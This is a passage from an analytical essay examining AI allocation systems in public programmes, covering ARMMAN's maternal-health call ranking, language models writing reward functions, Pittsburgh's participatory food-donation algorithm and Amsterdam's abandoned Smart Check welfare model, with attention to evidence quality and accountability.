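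*Beyond Listenership* (Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues, 2025) reports the next attempt, with 34,453 women who registered between October and December 2023. The researchers randomly assigned the women to two groups. In one, the decision-focused model selected 4,495 women for a call. They ran the same model on the other group and recorded the 4,495 women it would have selected, who received no call. This allowed them to compare women whom the model ranked alike. Health workers later surveyed 701 women who had received a call and 850 who had not, without knowing which group each woman belonged to.

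Three results became the headline.

| Answer in the survey | Without a call | With a call | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking iron pills after delivery | 23.4% | 28.3% | 0.098 |
| Taking calcium pills after delivery | 24.4% | 30.6% | 0.041 |
| Baby weighed 2.5 kg or more at birth | 76.6% | 83.6% | 0.008 |

Both the 2025 paper and the 2026 account describe all three improvements as statistically significant, but the p-value for the iron result is above the usual 0.05 threshold. The results tables cover 22 questions. If the calls had no effect and the answers were independent, there would be about a 30% chance of two or more p-values below 0.05.

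The figures also leave out the last of the three monthly cohorts (12,582 women), where the researchers found no significant difference. They explain that this cohort already listened more, so it had less to gain. That is plausible, but testing it would require another trial. The 2026 account reprints the same scores but omits the fact that they come from two of the three cohorts.

Another problem is that the researchers kept only women who had answered the health worker's call, 3,469 of the 4,495, but could not apply the same filter to women who were never called. People who pick up may be more likely to have their own phone or more free time. Everyone in the final comparison answered the survey call, which should reduce the difference between the groups but not remove it.

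The strangest result concerns birth weight. Tambe and Taneja describe mothers who received a call as nearly 9% "more capable of correctly reporting" their babies' weights, but 99% of the women in both groups said they knew the weight. According to the published scoring key, answers to the follow-up question earned credit if they were 2.5 or more, and 2.5 kg is the usual cutoff for low birth weight. A mother who correctly remembered that her baby weighed 2.3 kg would have scored zero. If the key is right, the survey found fewer small babies among the women who received a call. That would matter much more than better recall and would need much stronger evidence.

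Google's account also reports that women were about 22% more likely to take iron and 28% more likely to take calcium. Calculated from the detailed scores, these relative increases are 21% and 25%, or five and six percentage points. About seven in ten of the women who received a call were still not taking iron, and about the same share were not taking calcium.

The calls probably have a modest benefit, which is worthwhile for a cheap intervention. But the study compared calls with no calls. It had no round-robin group, in which the same number of women would be called in order, so it can't show that choosing women with AI did more for their health.

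### Who decided that 30 seconds was enough

The charity ARMMAN defined engagement as listening to 30 seconds of one call a week, according to *Public Health Calls for/with AI* (Ismail, Thakkar and colleagues, 2023), a study of the deployment that uses invented names for the charity and the company. Verma and colleagues (2023) likewise write that they consulted ARMMAN's experts when setting the definition.

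There were good reasons to use call length as the measure. The telephone provider records it automatically for every call, so the data is free and arrives weekly, as the model requires. To find out whether a woman takes her calcium, ARMMAN has to call her months later.

Still, 30 seconds of listening is a proxy measure, and it can err in either direction. A call that plays to an empty room for 31 seconds earns the full reward, but a call earns nothing if the woman hangs up after 25 seconds because she recognises advice she already follows. In early trials, the researchers found that events such as network outages caused sudden peaks and dips in engagement, which they had to filter out of the training data.

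The reward also gives every woman equal weight, even if she is expecting her first child at 17 or cannot read a leaflet. The 2024 study classed about half of the women in the programme as high-risk because of their schooling, income or lack of a phone, but used this only to decide whom to survey, not whom to call. Researchers have since worked on letting health staff change the reward with instructions in plain language.

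Mothers had some control over the service. They agreed to receive the messages and live calls, chose a time and a language, and could leave. They could also request a call, whatever their ranking, by ringing ARMMAN's number and hanging up, but few did. In the 2021 trial, such requests came to less than 10% of the calls that ARMMAN initiated in either calling group.

The published work doesn't describe mothers helping to choose the goal. Mate and colleagues state that in their trial "No interviews or research data or feedback was collected from the beneficiaries", and the ethnography by Ismail and colleagues covered callers, programme staff and developers. ARMMAN's staff talk to these women every day and may know what they need, and the charity limited the researchers in ways that probably served the mothers. For example, it discouraged repeated calls to women whose listening did not change,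 partly out of respect for them. But mothers could have told ARMMAN things that call records don't show, such as whether they wanted a call about listening or about their health.

### The builders as evaluators

The people who built SAHELI also did most of the evaluation. Google and ARMMAN staff co-wrote all the trial papers and the ethnography. For the 2023–24 health study, ARMMAN wrote the questions, carried out the survey and approved the study through its own ethics board. But the researchers registered that trial publicly, and they published the disappointing 2024 survey results and reported that they found no effect in the third cohort. They also printed the full tables, which much of the criticism above relies on.

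The team is less careful in its summaries than in its tables. In 2023 it said it had reached about 130,000 women and was "on track" to reach a million by the end of the year. The 2026 account gives a final figure of just over 350,000. At 1,000 calls a week, ringing that many women would take almost seven years, so the total must include many whom SAHELI considered but nobody called. Google also claims that about 30% of the women at highest risk of dropping out stayed in the programme. The nearest published result is the 32% reduction in engagement drops, which covers a whole trial group and isn't a count of high-risk women who stayed.

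It is hard to find a forum in Bovens's sense here. Google's researchers worked for free, so ARMMAN could end the partnership but had no fee to withhold. ARMMAN presumably answers to its funders, who would see the number of women reached. A mother who wasn't called had no reason to complain about the ranking, because nobody told her that she hadn't been chosen. If the model's prediction about her was wrong, she missed the call and neither organisation would have noticed.

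### The women who never got a call

Women not on the weekly list still received the recorded messages, and the researchers withheld no health information from anyone. Being left off the list therefore did much less harm than losing a benefit payment, but it meant missing the only personal contact the programme offered most women.

In the first week of the 2021 trial, the index selected women from only four of the 40 groups, and in the second week from seven, while round robin drew on 20. All of the index's first-week calls went to women who were not listening, compared with 64% of round robin's. By the end of the trial, 31% of the non-listeners called in the first week under the index were listening, compared with 14% of those called under round robin. Part of that gap exists because the index picked women who were easier to win back, as it is designed to do.

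Other women never entered the ranking, because the 2023–24 study included only those who had answered at least one recorded message in the previous four weeks, as a sign that their number still worked. The researchers removed 14,483 of the 34,453 women as inactive before the model chose anyone. Some had probably changed their number or lost interest, and others may have lost a pregnancy or the use of a phone. The rule saves health workers from wasting time on dead numbers, but it also excludes the women who have lost touch completely, and a phone-based programme can only find out what happened to them by calling.

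The health surveys can't fill this gap because both covered only women whom the model had selected or, in the control group, would have selected. They don't show whether women with low scores were managing well without a call. A survey of a few hundred of these women would help settle whether ARMMAN should reserve some calls, or some home visits, for women like Chitra.

There is still a strong case for the index. Round robin gives more kinds of women a turn, but in the 2021 trial it had almost no measurable effect. If ARMMAN has only phone calls to give, spreading them evenly may leave more women without information. But that argument depends on a week of listening being equally valuable to every woman, which the trials did not test.

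### From mMitra to a national programme

Verma and colleagues do not say why the project ended or whether ARMMAN still ranks women this way. Based on the deployment, they recommend using methods that account for scarcity from the start, testing the whole system with the charity, and leaving conversations with mothers to health workers. They also stress the need to measure more than listening. The first health survey of SAHELI's effects began in September 2023, about 17 months after the system went live.

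The Google team has since turned to Kilkari, a much larger programme of recorded messages that ARMMAN runs with India's health ministry, but SAHELI's method did not transfer easily. In *Improving Health Information Access in the World’s Largest Maternal Mobile Health Program*, Lalan, Verma and colleagues (2024) found problems with assuming that next week's listening depends only on this week's state, and proposed a model that uses a longer history.

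Another Kilkari model chooses when to send each woman her recorded message. In a short pilot with about 17,500 participants in the state of Odisha, it increased the share of calls women answered by as much as 12% in certain time slots, according to Tambe and Taneja. The model avoids much of SAHELI's difficulty, because giving one woman a better time need not deprive another of a call. However, its success is measured by whether a woman answers, which is less closely tied to her health than whether she listens for 30 seconds.

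## Letting a language model turn a health programme's aims into a scoring rule

SAHELI gave every woman's week of listening the same value. If ARMMAN had wanted to favour women who share a phone, somebody would have had to rewrite the reward function, the formula that sets how many points each woman's listening earns. Few health officials can do that. *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks* (Behari, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed that an official describe the priority in a sentence and a language model write the formula.

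The researchers tested the Decision-Language Model only in simulation, with anonymised ARMMAN records of 7,668 mothers from 2022, so their results show what kind of rules a language model writes but not how those rules would affect mothers. The model is closer to an AI agent than SAHELI was, because it proposes rules, tries them out and picks one without further instructions. The rule it picks would determine whom health workers call, although the model makes no calls itself.

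### From a sentence to a formula

One of the 16 test sentences reads "While still prioritizing all, slightly focus on the oldest by age distribution." The program sends this to Gemini Pro, a Google language model, along with some instructions for writing code and a numbered list of facts about each woman, such as her age bracket, language, schooling, income and whose phone she uses. Gemini replies with a reward function in a single line of code. In one run it proposed these two:

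- Rule 1: 3 points for each woman who is listening, plus 4 more if she is over 30.
- Rule 2: 0.1 points for each woman who is listening, plus 2 more if she is over 40.

For each rule, the program trains a policy for allocating calls, simulates several weeks, and calculates each group's share of the total listening. Women aged 51 to 60 accounted for 28.2% under Rule 1 and 31.7% under Rule 2. The program then shows Gemini both rules with their percentages and prompts it to choose the rule that best fits the sentence. Gemini chose Rule 2. The program includes the chosen rule in the next request as an example to improve on, and keeps the final choice after two rounds.

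Rule 2 gives an older woman's listening 21 times the weight of a younger woman's, which is much more than "slightly focus" suggests. Even more strangely, nearly a third of the simulated listening came from women in their fifties, although the programme was for pregnant women and new mothers. A midwife would have asked what was wrong with the data, but the program prompted Gemini to return only the number of the better rule.

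### How close the rules came to human-written ones

The researchers wrote their own reward function for each sentence and treated it as the correct answer. On their scale, calling women at random scores 0 and using their reward function scores 1.

| Rule | Average score over 16 sentences |
|---|---|
| Equal points for every woman, as in SAHELI | 0.57 |
| Gemini's rules, without simulation and choice | 0.85 |
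| Gemini's rules, with simulation and choice | 0.92 |

The paper's main text gives the last two figures as 0.87 and 0.93. The full version beat the equal-points rule on all 16 sentences, which isn't surprising, since the test measures success at a priority that the equal-points rule ignores. The full version scored at least 0.90 on 11 sentences and did worst, at 0.74, on the one about giving some weight to women with little education.

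Behari and colleagues describe this as near human-level performance, but the sample request they print gives Gemini a worked example for a different priority. The example's weights are 0.1 and 2, the same as in the human-written rules. It also defines "older" as the 51-to-60 bracket, which is half the answer to the sentence about the oldest women. The human-written rule for that sentence has the same 21-to-1 ratio as Rule 2, so Gemini may have scored well partly by copying the researchers' conventions.

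A rule can also score highly without making sense to a reader. For the sentence about favouring women who don't own their phone, Gemini's rules scored 0.97, yet on average they used only 17% of the features in the human-written rule, which were all about phone ownership. The paper suggests, for a similar sentence, that the model may find other features that correlate with the intended ones. That might get the calls to roughly the right women. But the paper also counts readable code as an advantage of its method, and a woman who wanted to know why she hadn't received a call could read most of these rules without learning that phone ownership had anything to do with it.

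### What "technically challenged" means

In the vaguest sentence, the researchers asked the model to "infer technical challenges in reaching the phone that could indicate 'at-risk' beneficiaries". They labelled this task "technically challenged" and meant women whose phone belongs to a husband or to the family. In the published run, Gemini chose a rule that gives each listening woman 1 point, plus 5 if she is aged 10 to 20, 4 if she is 21 to 30, 3 if she speaks Gujarati and 2 if she uses a family phone, but nothing extra if she uses her husband's phone.

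Asha and Chitra, two of the invented women from the last section, show how much this matters. Suppose Asha is 19 and owns her phone, while Chitra is 35 and uses her husband's, and neither speaks Gujarati. Multiplying each woman's one-week index by her points gives the following.

| Rule | Asha | Chitra | Who gets the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal points | 1 × 0.36 = 0.36 | 1 × 0.045 = 0.045 | Asha |
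| Researchers' rule | 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.036 | 2.1 × 0.045 = 0.095 | Chitra |
| Gemini's rule | 6 × 0.36 = 2.16 | 1 × 0.045 = 0.045 | Asha |

Under Gemini's rule, the kind of woman the sentence was written to help would therefore not get a call. She would get one under the researchers' rule, but it would raise her chance of listening by only five percentage points.

Behari and colleagues acknowledge that the model's choice was wrong here. Their safeguard is to have health experts watch the simulated percentages and step in, but that would probably have failed in this case. Women without their own phone accounted for 66.2% of the listening under the rule Gemini chose and 65.3% under the one it rejected, so an expert who looked only at the percentages would have had no reason to object. She would have had to read the formula and question why it included Gujarati.

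Under SAHELI, ARMMAN's experts and the researchers fixed the goal once. With the Decision-Language Model, whoever types the request makes part of that decision, and the language model makes the rest when it interprets the request and when it judges its own proposals. If Chitra doesn't get a call, the official can say she asked for the right thing, while the developer can blame the official's vague wording. The language model thus adds another contributor to the problem of many hands.

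One benefit is that ARMMAN's staff could change a priority by writing a sentence, without waiting for researchers at Harvard, and the sentence would leave a dated record of what the charity was trying to do. A trustee would find it easier to disagree with "favour women who share a phone" than with a line of code. But all 16 sentences were in English, and although the researchers worked with ARMMAN on them, the paper reports no test in which health workers or mothers wrote their own.

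### Taking the last choice away from the model

Many priorities name more than one group. If an official asks for more calls to low-income women and to older women, a call to a young woman on a low income does not help the older group. Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024) found in *Balancing Act* that the Decision-Language Model handled such requests unpredictably. It sometimes strongly favoured one group, or chose a scoring rule when another on its list was better for both.

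Their alternative, the Social Choice Language Model, still has Gemini write 20 candidate rules. A separate program, the adjudicator, then scores each candidate on each part of the request and combines the scores with a formula the user has picked, which can be their sum, their product or the lowest score. Economists call such a formula a social welfare function.

Suppose reward function A raises listening by 30% among low-income women and 2% among older women, while reward function B raises it by 14% and 12%.

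| Welfare rule | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 32 | 26 | A |
| Product | 60 | 168 | B |
| Minimum | 2 | 12 | B |

Neither option is better for both groups, so computation alone cannot show which is right. Under the sum, a large gain for one group can make up for a small gain for the other. The minimum depends only on the group that does worse, so B would score higher even if low-income women gained 300% under A. The product is a compromise that favours balanced gains but still takes the total into account.

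The scores are estimates. Verma and colleagues prove that if every score lies between 0.9 times and 1/0.9 times its true value, the chosen rule can fall short of the best by at most 1 − 0.9², or 19%. In the example, A's total of 32 might be estimated at 28.8 and B's 26 at 28.9. Choosing by the sum would then wrongly select B and lose 6 of a possible 32, or 18.75%, just under the limit.

This guarantee requires positive scores, but the main scoring method measures change from the equal-points rule, which is negative whenever a group loses. Two negative scores multiply to a positive product. A reward function that left the two groups 6% and 5% worse off would therefore score 30, beating the 20 scored by one that left them 5% and 4% better off, unless someone first shifted the scores above zero.

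The guarantee is also of little use if the model misinterprets the request. To score a candidate reward function on "low income", the adjudicator simulates the candidate and measures the outcome with another reward function, which Gemini has written for that phrase alone. If Gemini misinterpreted "technically challenged", the scores for that phrase would therefore be wrong, and the welfare rule would balance the wrong aims.

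### What the simulations found

The main experiment simulated 2,100 women over 12 weeks, with 210 calls a week. The women's characteristics and their listening without calls came from ARMMAN's data. The researchers generated the effects of calls artificially, because the charity had made too few calls to estimate them well. They tried 12 requests, each naming two groups, such as women with low income and women with high education.

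Compared with equal points, the Decision-Language Model raised listening by a combined 6.2% (the two groups' percentage changes added together), but the group that did worse lost 5.3% on average. The Social Choice Language Model achieved a combined gain of 21.5% when its welfare rule was the sum, and the worse-off group gained 2.2%. When the rule was the minimum, the combined gain was 11.5% and the worse-off group gained 2.1%. The minimum rule is supposed to protect the worse-off group, but it did no better for that group than the sum rule and almost halved the combined gain.

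In those figures, "low" and "high" mean the most extreme bracket of age, income or education. The paper also reports results for broader definitions.

| Brackets that count as "low" or "high" | Sum rule: combined change | Sum rule: worse-off group | Minimum rule: combined change | Minimum rule: worse-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | +21.5% | +2.2% | +11.5% | +2.1% |
| Two | +10.6% | −1.2% | +7.9% | +0.3% |
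| Three | −3.4% | −4.4% | −0.4% | −2.0% |

Verma and colleagues see "very similar trends" across the readings, and their method stays ahead of the Decision-Language Model throughout. But the differences matter more to an official. On the second reading, the minimum rule does protect the worse-off group. On the third, both rules leave the favoured groups with less listening than equal points would. Counting three brackets is a loose reading, since the three youngest age brackets include nearly every mother. Even so, the official's definition of "low income" can matter more than her choice of welfare rule, and the request doesn't define the term.

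The best evidence for moving the choice outside the language model comes from a test of side effects. Favouring low-income women can take calls away from educated women, whom the official never mentioned. Telling the Decision-Language Model to avoid such shifts barely reduced them (from 0.30 to 0.28 on the paper's measure), and the favoured groups' combined gain of 6.8% disappeared. When the adjudicator scored the shifts as a separate aim, they fell from 0.32 to 0.10 and the favoured groups gained slightly more than before. An instruction seems to work much better when the program measures whether it is followed than when the program only passes it to the model.

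The quality of the scores matters just as much. The researchers also tried a version that needed less computation, in which Gemini rated each candidate from 1 to 5. With the sum rule, the combined gain fell to 8.7% and the worse-off group lost 6.5%. That loss was larger than under the Decision-Language Model, so the paper's claim that this version beat all the alternatives is not true on that measure.

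### Who chooses the welfare rule

A forum can question a stated welfare rule. If ARMMAN's trustees asked why older women had gained so little, staff could show them A and B and explain that they had chosen the sum. With the Decision-Language Model, staff could truthfully say only that Gemini had selected A.

But visibility is only the first part of accountability in Bovens's sense. *Balancing Act* borrows its method from the theory of voting, and its "voters" are the clauses of the official's request. A group such as low-income women or women who work nights has a vote only if the official mentions it, and that vote counts towards whatever Gemini takes the group's interest to be. The official also decides whether to add a clause protecting groups she hasn't named.

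She also picks the welfare rule, and nothing in the design stops her from running all three and keeping the result she likes. ARMMAN could prevent this by choosing the rule before anyone sees the candidates and recording the reasons, but it would still be accountable only to itself.

A charity could let mothers choose the welfare rule, which is probably the easiest part of the system to hand over. Many people would have a view on whether to help as much as possible in total or to make sure that neither group falls far behind, though few would want to debate whether a listener should earn 0.1 points or 2. Verma and colleagues say their model could be extended to combine requests from several users, and stakeholders in a food-donation project in Pittsburgh have voted on comparable questions. Publishing the rule makes the official's decision easier to understand, but it doesn't make her accountable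 for that decision unless somebody outside the charity can choose the rule or at least demand a change to it.

### Later versions

Most work from 2025 takes other approaches. Xiong and Tambe (2025), in *VORTEX*, worry that letting a language model write the whole reward function may sacrifice the programme's original aim. Their system keeps the original reward, and the model adds a bonus for favoured groups. After each simulation, the model compares the results with those of the previous round and adjusts the bonus. In their illustration, one adjustment lowers the programme's score from 82.4 to 80.7 and raises coverage of the favoured group from 22.0% to 27.5%.

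The official never has to say how much listening she would give up for that coverage. Xiong and Tambe present this as a convenience, but it also means nobody has to defend the trade-off. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the system ends at a point where neither aim can improve without hurting the other. However, both A and B in the earlier example meet that standard.

In *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025), Kim, Verma and colleagues train smaller models to write the scoring rules, because charities with sensitive data often can't use the large commercial models and repeated simulation takes a lot of computing. Training requires many pairs of reward functions, each labelled to show which one fits the request better. In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), the same researchers explain that human labels would have cost too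 much, so they used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to label 9,500 pairs. They also used it to judge the finished models.

The researchers' method aims to make the trained model more cautious when the labels are unreliable. One test request was to prefer young and elderly women. A model trained in the standard way also gave extra points for little schooling and low income, though the request mentioned neither. The cautious model stopped giving points for low income but still gave them for little schooling. The researchers note that low education can be an indirect sign of youth, but ARMMAN already has each woman's age bracket.

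*A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) describes this kind of system as a way for decisions to track "evolving human policy priorities". So far, the priorities have come from test sentences written by researchers. None of the papers on these language models reports a trial with real calls, and the field studies in the 2026 account by Verma and colleagues tested SAHELI. Researchers could begin a trial before making any calls by showing health workers and mothers the rules a model has written from their own sentences and asking whether the rules match what they meant.

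## Food donations in Pittsburgh and welfare checks in Amsterdam: affected people help decide

Shops and caterers call 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, when they have food about to expire. A dispatcher picks a pantry, shelter or other organisation to receive it, and a volunteer drives it there. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a year in which donors, drivers, recipient organisations and staff helped design an algorithm for choosing the recipient.

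In Amsterdam, by contrast, city officials first planned a model to select welfare applications for investigation. When they then took the plan to a council that represents welfare recipients, the council told them to stop.

The Pittsburgh algorithm ranks organisations for a dispatcher, and the Amsterdam model scored applications for investigators, so neither was an AI agent. The two cases show how much say people can get over a system's goal before it starts work, but not how people would supervise a system that acts by itself.

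### Turning answers into a voter

412 Food Rescue wanted an algorithm to reduce the load on its dispatchers, who each handled more than 100 donations on a busy day, and to distribute food more evenly. 20% of the recipient organisations were getting 70% of the food, often because they were the convenient choice. Changing this conflicts with drivers' interests. Donors tend to be in wealthier areas, so sending food to the nearest organisation saves drivers time but favours neighbourhoods that need it less.

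The researchers recruited 23 participants: the three staff who oversaw matching, eight people from recipient organisations (one of them an animal shelter), six volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one) and six donors. The researchers had identified eight factors from earlier interviews, including travel time, the neighbourhood's poverty rate, the number of people an organisation served and the weeks since its last donation.

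Each participant then spent an hour answering 40 to 50 questions about pairs of imaginary organisations. A typical choice might be between a shelter ten minutes away that received food last week and a pantry 40 minutes away, in a poorer area, that has received nothing for two months. A program used the answers to estimate how much weight the participant gave each factor.

The resulting model is a weighted sum. Suppose every factor runs from 0 to 1, and the shelter scores 0.1 for travel time and 0.2 for poverty, while the pantry scores 0.7 and 0.9. A dispatcher with weights of −0.9 for travel time and 0.5 for poverty would prefer the shelter, which totals 0.01 to the pantry's −0.18. A volunteer with weights of −0.4 and 0.6 would prefer the pantry, which totals 0.26 to the shelter's 0.08.

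Participants who stayed on also wrote their own scoring rules by hand. They compared their handwritten model with the learned one on 50 new questions and chose the one that represented them better. For the 14 people with complete results, the learned models predicted 83% of answers on average and the handwritten ones 78%. Ten of the 15 who reached this stage chose the learned model. One shelter director kept his handwritten rule even though it predicted fewer of his answers (76% against 90%), because he thought policy should come from principles and didn't trust his case-by-case choices.

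The method used to ask people about their priorities affected their answers. One staff member's handwritten rule favoured poor neighbourhoods, but when she answered questions about pairs, she thought about the day's logistics and favoured short trips. She chose the model based on those answers because it was more practical. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), a study of how practitioners involve the public, quotes a developer on a resource-allocation project who likewise found that many people's priorities were very different by the end of the questions than at the start.

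Eight of the 23 participants left before they could inspect and choose a model, mostly because their schedules or jobs had changed, but the final algorithm still used their models.

### One vote, worked through

When a donation arrives, every participant's model ranks all the organisations that could take it. The program combines the rankings with a Borda count, a voting method that gives each organisation points for its place in each ranking. With three organisations, first place earns two points, second place one and third place none.

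The votes were weighted. Nearly all the participants thought a group's influence should depend on its role, and on average they gave 46% of the votes to staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Dividing these shares among the 23 models gives each staff member about 15 votes in 100 and each recipient organisation about three.

Here is an invented vote in which the members of each group happen to agree. The shelter is near the donor, the pantry is far away in the poorest area, and an after-school club is in between.

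| Group | Votes | First (2 points) | Second (1 point) | Third (0 points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | Shelter | Club | Pantry |
| Recipient organisations | 24 | Pantry | Club | Shelter |
| Volunteers | 19 | Pantry | Shelter | Club |
| Donors | 11 | Pantry | Club | Shelter |

The shelter gets 46 × 2 points from staff and 19 × 1 from volunteers, a total of 111. The pantry gets 54 × 2 = 108, and the club gets 81. The shelter comes first, although three of the four groups, with 54% of the votes between them, preferred the pantry. With equal weights, the pantry would have won with 150 points, and the shelter and the club would have had 75 each.

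The volunteers could have changed the result by falsely ranking the shelter last, which would have given it a score of 92, the club 100 and the pantry 108. Lee and colleagues think such tactics are virtually impossible in practice, because each model votes on many donations that nobody can predict. Their reasoning is convincing for a lie aimed at a single delivery, but less so for one that serves a lasting interest, such as a large pantry exaggerating how much size should matter.

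Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, look for voting methods under which nobody gains by lying. They prove that, for weighted-sum models like these, voting separately on each choice between two options is one such method, and picking one participant at random and following that person's model is another. Most charities would probably be reluctant to explain the second method to a pantry that had just missed out on a donation.

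In Pittsburgh, the algorithm showed a dispatcher the top 12 organisations, with each one's score and its average rank in each group, and the dispatcher made the final choice. Almost all participants liked this, since a dispatcher may know, for example, that a certain organisation loves peaches and bakes pies with them.

### Fairer on paper

To test the algorithm, the researchers replayed 1,760 donations from March to August 2018 and compared its choices with those the dispatchers had made.

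| Measure | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Median distance from donor to recipient | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |
| Median donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Share of donations going to the less-served half of organisations | about 5% | about 20% |
| Inequality of donations (Gini index, where 0 is equal and 100 is one organisation getting everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate in the recipients' areas | 18.3% | 21.6% |

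The food would have gone to more organisations, in poorer places, over slightly shorter distances. This is encouraging because many people at the charity had expected fairer allocation to require longer distances.

But the comparison makes the algorithm look better than it is. The dispatchers had to find an organisation that would accept the donation. The simulation left out organisations that were closed or didn't handle that type of food, but it couldn't leave out those that would have refused that afternoon because their fridge was full.

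It also can't show that participation produced the improvement. The researchers compared their algorithm with human dispatchers and with random choice, which spread donations even more evenly (a Gini index of 32), but not with an algorithm that the staff had designed alone. Any program that tracks who hasn't received food lately would probably spread donations more evenly than a human dispatcher. The researchers could have run the same donations through only the three staff models to find out what the other 20 participants added.

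### What the charity uses now

Lee and colleagues said their next step was a field deployment. The tool that followed, Suggested Nonprofits, ranks recipients for dispatchers at 412 Food Rescue and other organisations on the same software platform. Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing data for fairer food distribution*, the platform's own account, credits research with Lee but does not describe voting or models of individual stakeholders.

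The tool removes organisations that are closed or can't take the food, then moves up those that are close to the donor or haven't received anything for a while. It does not use data on food insecurity, because the figures have gaps in some of the areas where the platform operates. That technical reason is sensible, but it leaves the ranking with the two factors that staff had weighted most heavily in 2019: travel time and time since the last donation. The other groups had given roughly equal weight to most factors, including poverty and food access. One volunteer in the study had worried that staff gave too little weight to poverty and food access.

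Some evidence suggests that the tool helps. Ridge reports in *People over algorithms* that deliveries have doubled since the launch at the quarter of sites that had been receiving the fewest. However, Ridge works for the platform and gives no comparison group. Some of these sites would have received more the next year anyway, just as some of the busiest would have received less, and going from one delivery to two is easier than going from 50 to 100.

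412 Food Rescue has since adopted a more advanced system. *RescueLens* (2025) describes it as a tool built on a language model that sorts volunteers' comments, suggests which donors and recipients staff should contact, and updates the directions for drivers. On a labelled test set, it found 96% of the problems volunteers had reported, and 71% of the problems it flagged were real. The tool makes drivers' complaints more likely to be noticed, but families who find the pantry empty can't comment through the app.

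### After the childcare benefits scandal

Amsterdam's officials wanted to avoid repeating a national disaster. Between 2005 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud and ordered them to repay the benefits in full, which for many meant tens of thousands of euros. Some were accused over a missing signature or an undeclared change in income. The authority used a risk-scoring model that counted foreign nationality as a risk factor, and its investigations disproportionately harmed families with foreign backgrounds.

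People caused much of this harm without using a model. The law had no hardship clause, and fraud teams often treated whole groups of parents as suspects because they assumed 80% were guilty. Several forums could have intervened. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the authority and recommended compensation for one group of parents, and an in-house lawyer warned of unlawful conduct the same year. But the country's highest administrative court upheld the strict approach until October 2019. Some of the children had grown up by the time the government resigned in January 2021.

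### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Guo, Geiger and Braun (2025) describe the city's model in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application and can pass it to investigators. The investigators may ask for bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home, and payment may be delayed in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong.

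Smart Check would have taken over the caseworker's role in choosing whom to investigate. According to city documents, the aim was to carry out fewer investigations and find errors in a larger share of them, which anyone could check afterwards. One document projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer residents facing debt collection.

Amsterdam took more care than most. It used a model whose reasoning people can inspect, based on 15 factors such as an applicant's assets and previous benefit claims. It left out nationality, gender and age, and tried to leave out proxies for them, such as postcodes. Officials consulted academics, tested for bias, hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the work and planned a pilot before any full launch. Investigators, not the model, would decide what was wrong with an application.

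In autumn 2021, officials also presented the plan to the Participation Council, a 15-member body of benefit recipients and advocates that advises the city. They came back for two more meetings, and the council got some changes, including fewer variables and the removal of age. In March 2022, the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. It called the model disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and took no further part.

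The arithmetic supports the council's worry. If 30 of 1,000 applications were fraudulent, a hypothetical model that caught 80% of the fraud and wrongly flagged 10% of honest applicants would flag 24 frauds and 97 honest people, so about four in five of those under suspicion would have done nothing wrong. The city's fair reply was that Smart Check looked for significant errors of any kind, which are much more common than fraud. Catching an error early can also spare someone a debt later. But the council mainly objected to giving people a suspicion score when they ask for help, and these figures can't settle whether that is acceptable.

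The city went ahead. The first version of Smart Check wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch ones. The team changed how much different past cases counted in training, and the bias almost disappeared in tests. But when the city tried the corrected model on real applications in 2023, it now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often than others. It was also no better than caseworkers at picking out the applications that needed investigating.

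In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the project. It had cost about €500,000, an estimate because existing staff did most of the work, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Caseworkers, who can also be biased, continued to choose whom to investigate.

Amsterdam deserves credit for how it handled Smart Check's failure. It had said what success would look like, tested for it, stopped when the results were bad and let journalists examine the model. Other cities can learn from this record. But the city ended Smart Check because of the poor results, 20 months after the people it would have scored had asked the city to stop. If the pilot had gone well, the city would probably have kept the model despite the council's letter.

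### Being asked, writing the rule and saying no

Researchers have several scales for participation. *Funding AI for Good* (Lin, Kawakami and colleagues, 2026) describes one that runs from consulting people, to including them, to collaborating with them, to letting them own the project. For Pittsburgh and Amsterdam, it is more useful to separate three powers, because a group can have one without the others.

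| Group | Did anyone consult it? | Did it shape the rule? | Could it stop the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff of 412 Food Rescue | Yes | Yes, with 46% of the votes | Yes |
| Recipient organisations in Pittsburgh | Yes | Yes, with 24% of the votes | No, though they could turn down food |
| People who eat the food | No | No | No |
| Amsterdam's Participation Council | Yes | Slightly | No |

Pittsburgh's recipient organisations had much more influence over the rule than Amsterdam's council did. They also wanted the service, and the worst a bad ranking could do was send the food elsewhere, whereas the system in Amsterdam could lead to a home visit. People who expect only harm from a system have little reason to help design it, and inviting them to do so can look like asking them to settle minor details of something they don't want.

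There is a serious argument against giving such a group a veto. The city owes a duty to taxpayers as well as applicants, and it will investigate some people whichever method it uses. A council of 15 people, which welfare recipients did not necessarily elect, could block a model that treated recipients better than caseworkers do. Elected officials should probably keep the final decision. But they could agree to answer an objection in public before the pilot starts and to let the elected city council vote on it, which would have delayed Amsterdam's pilot by a few weeks.

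Katzman, Green and Dillahunt (2026), in *Designing for Proactive Accountability*, address a related problem by drawing on Detroit's food sovereignty movement, which wants residents to control their own food supply. They argue that the usual top-down ways of governing technology leave marginalised communities with little power until the harm has happened. An applicant whom Smart Check wrongly flagged could have appealed, but by then she would already have shown a stranger her bank statements.

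### Who takes part, and for how much

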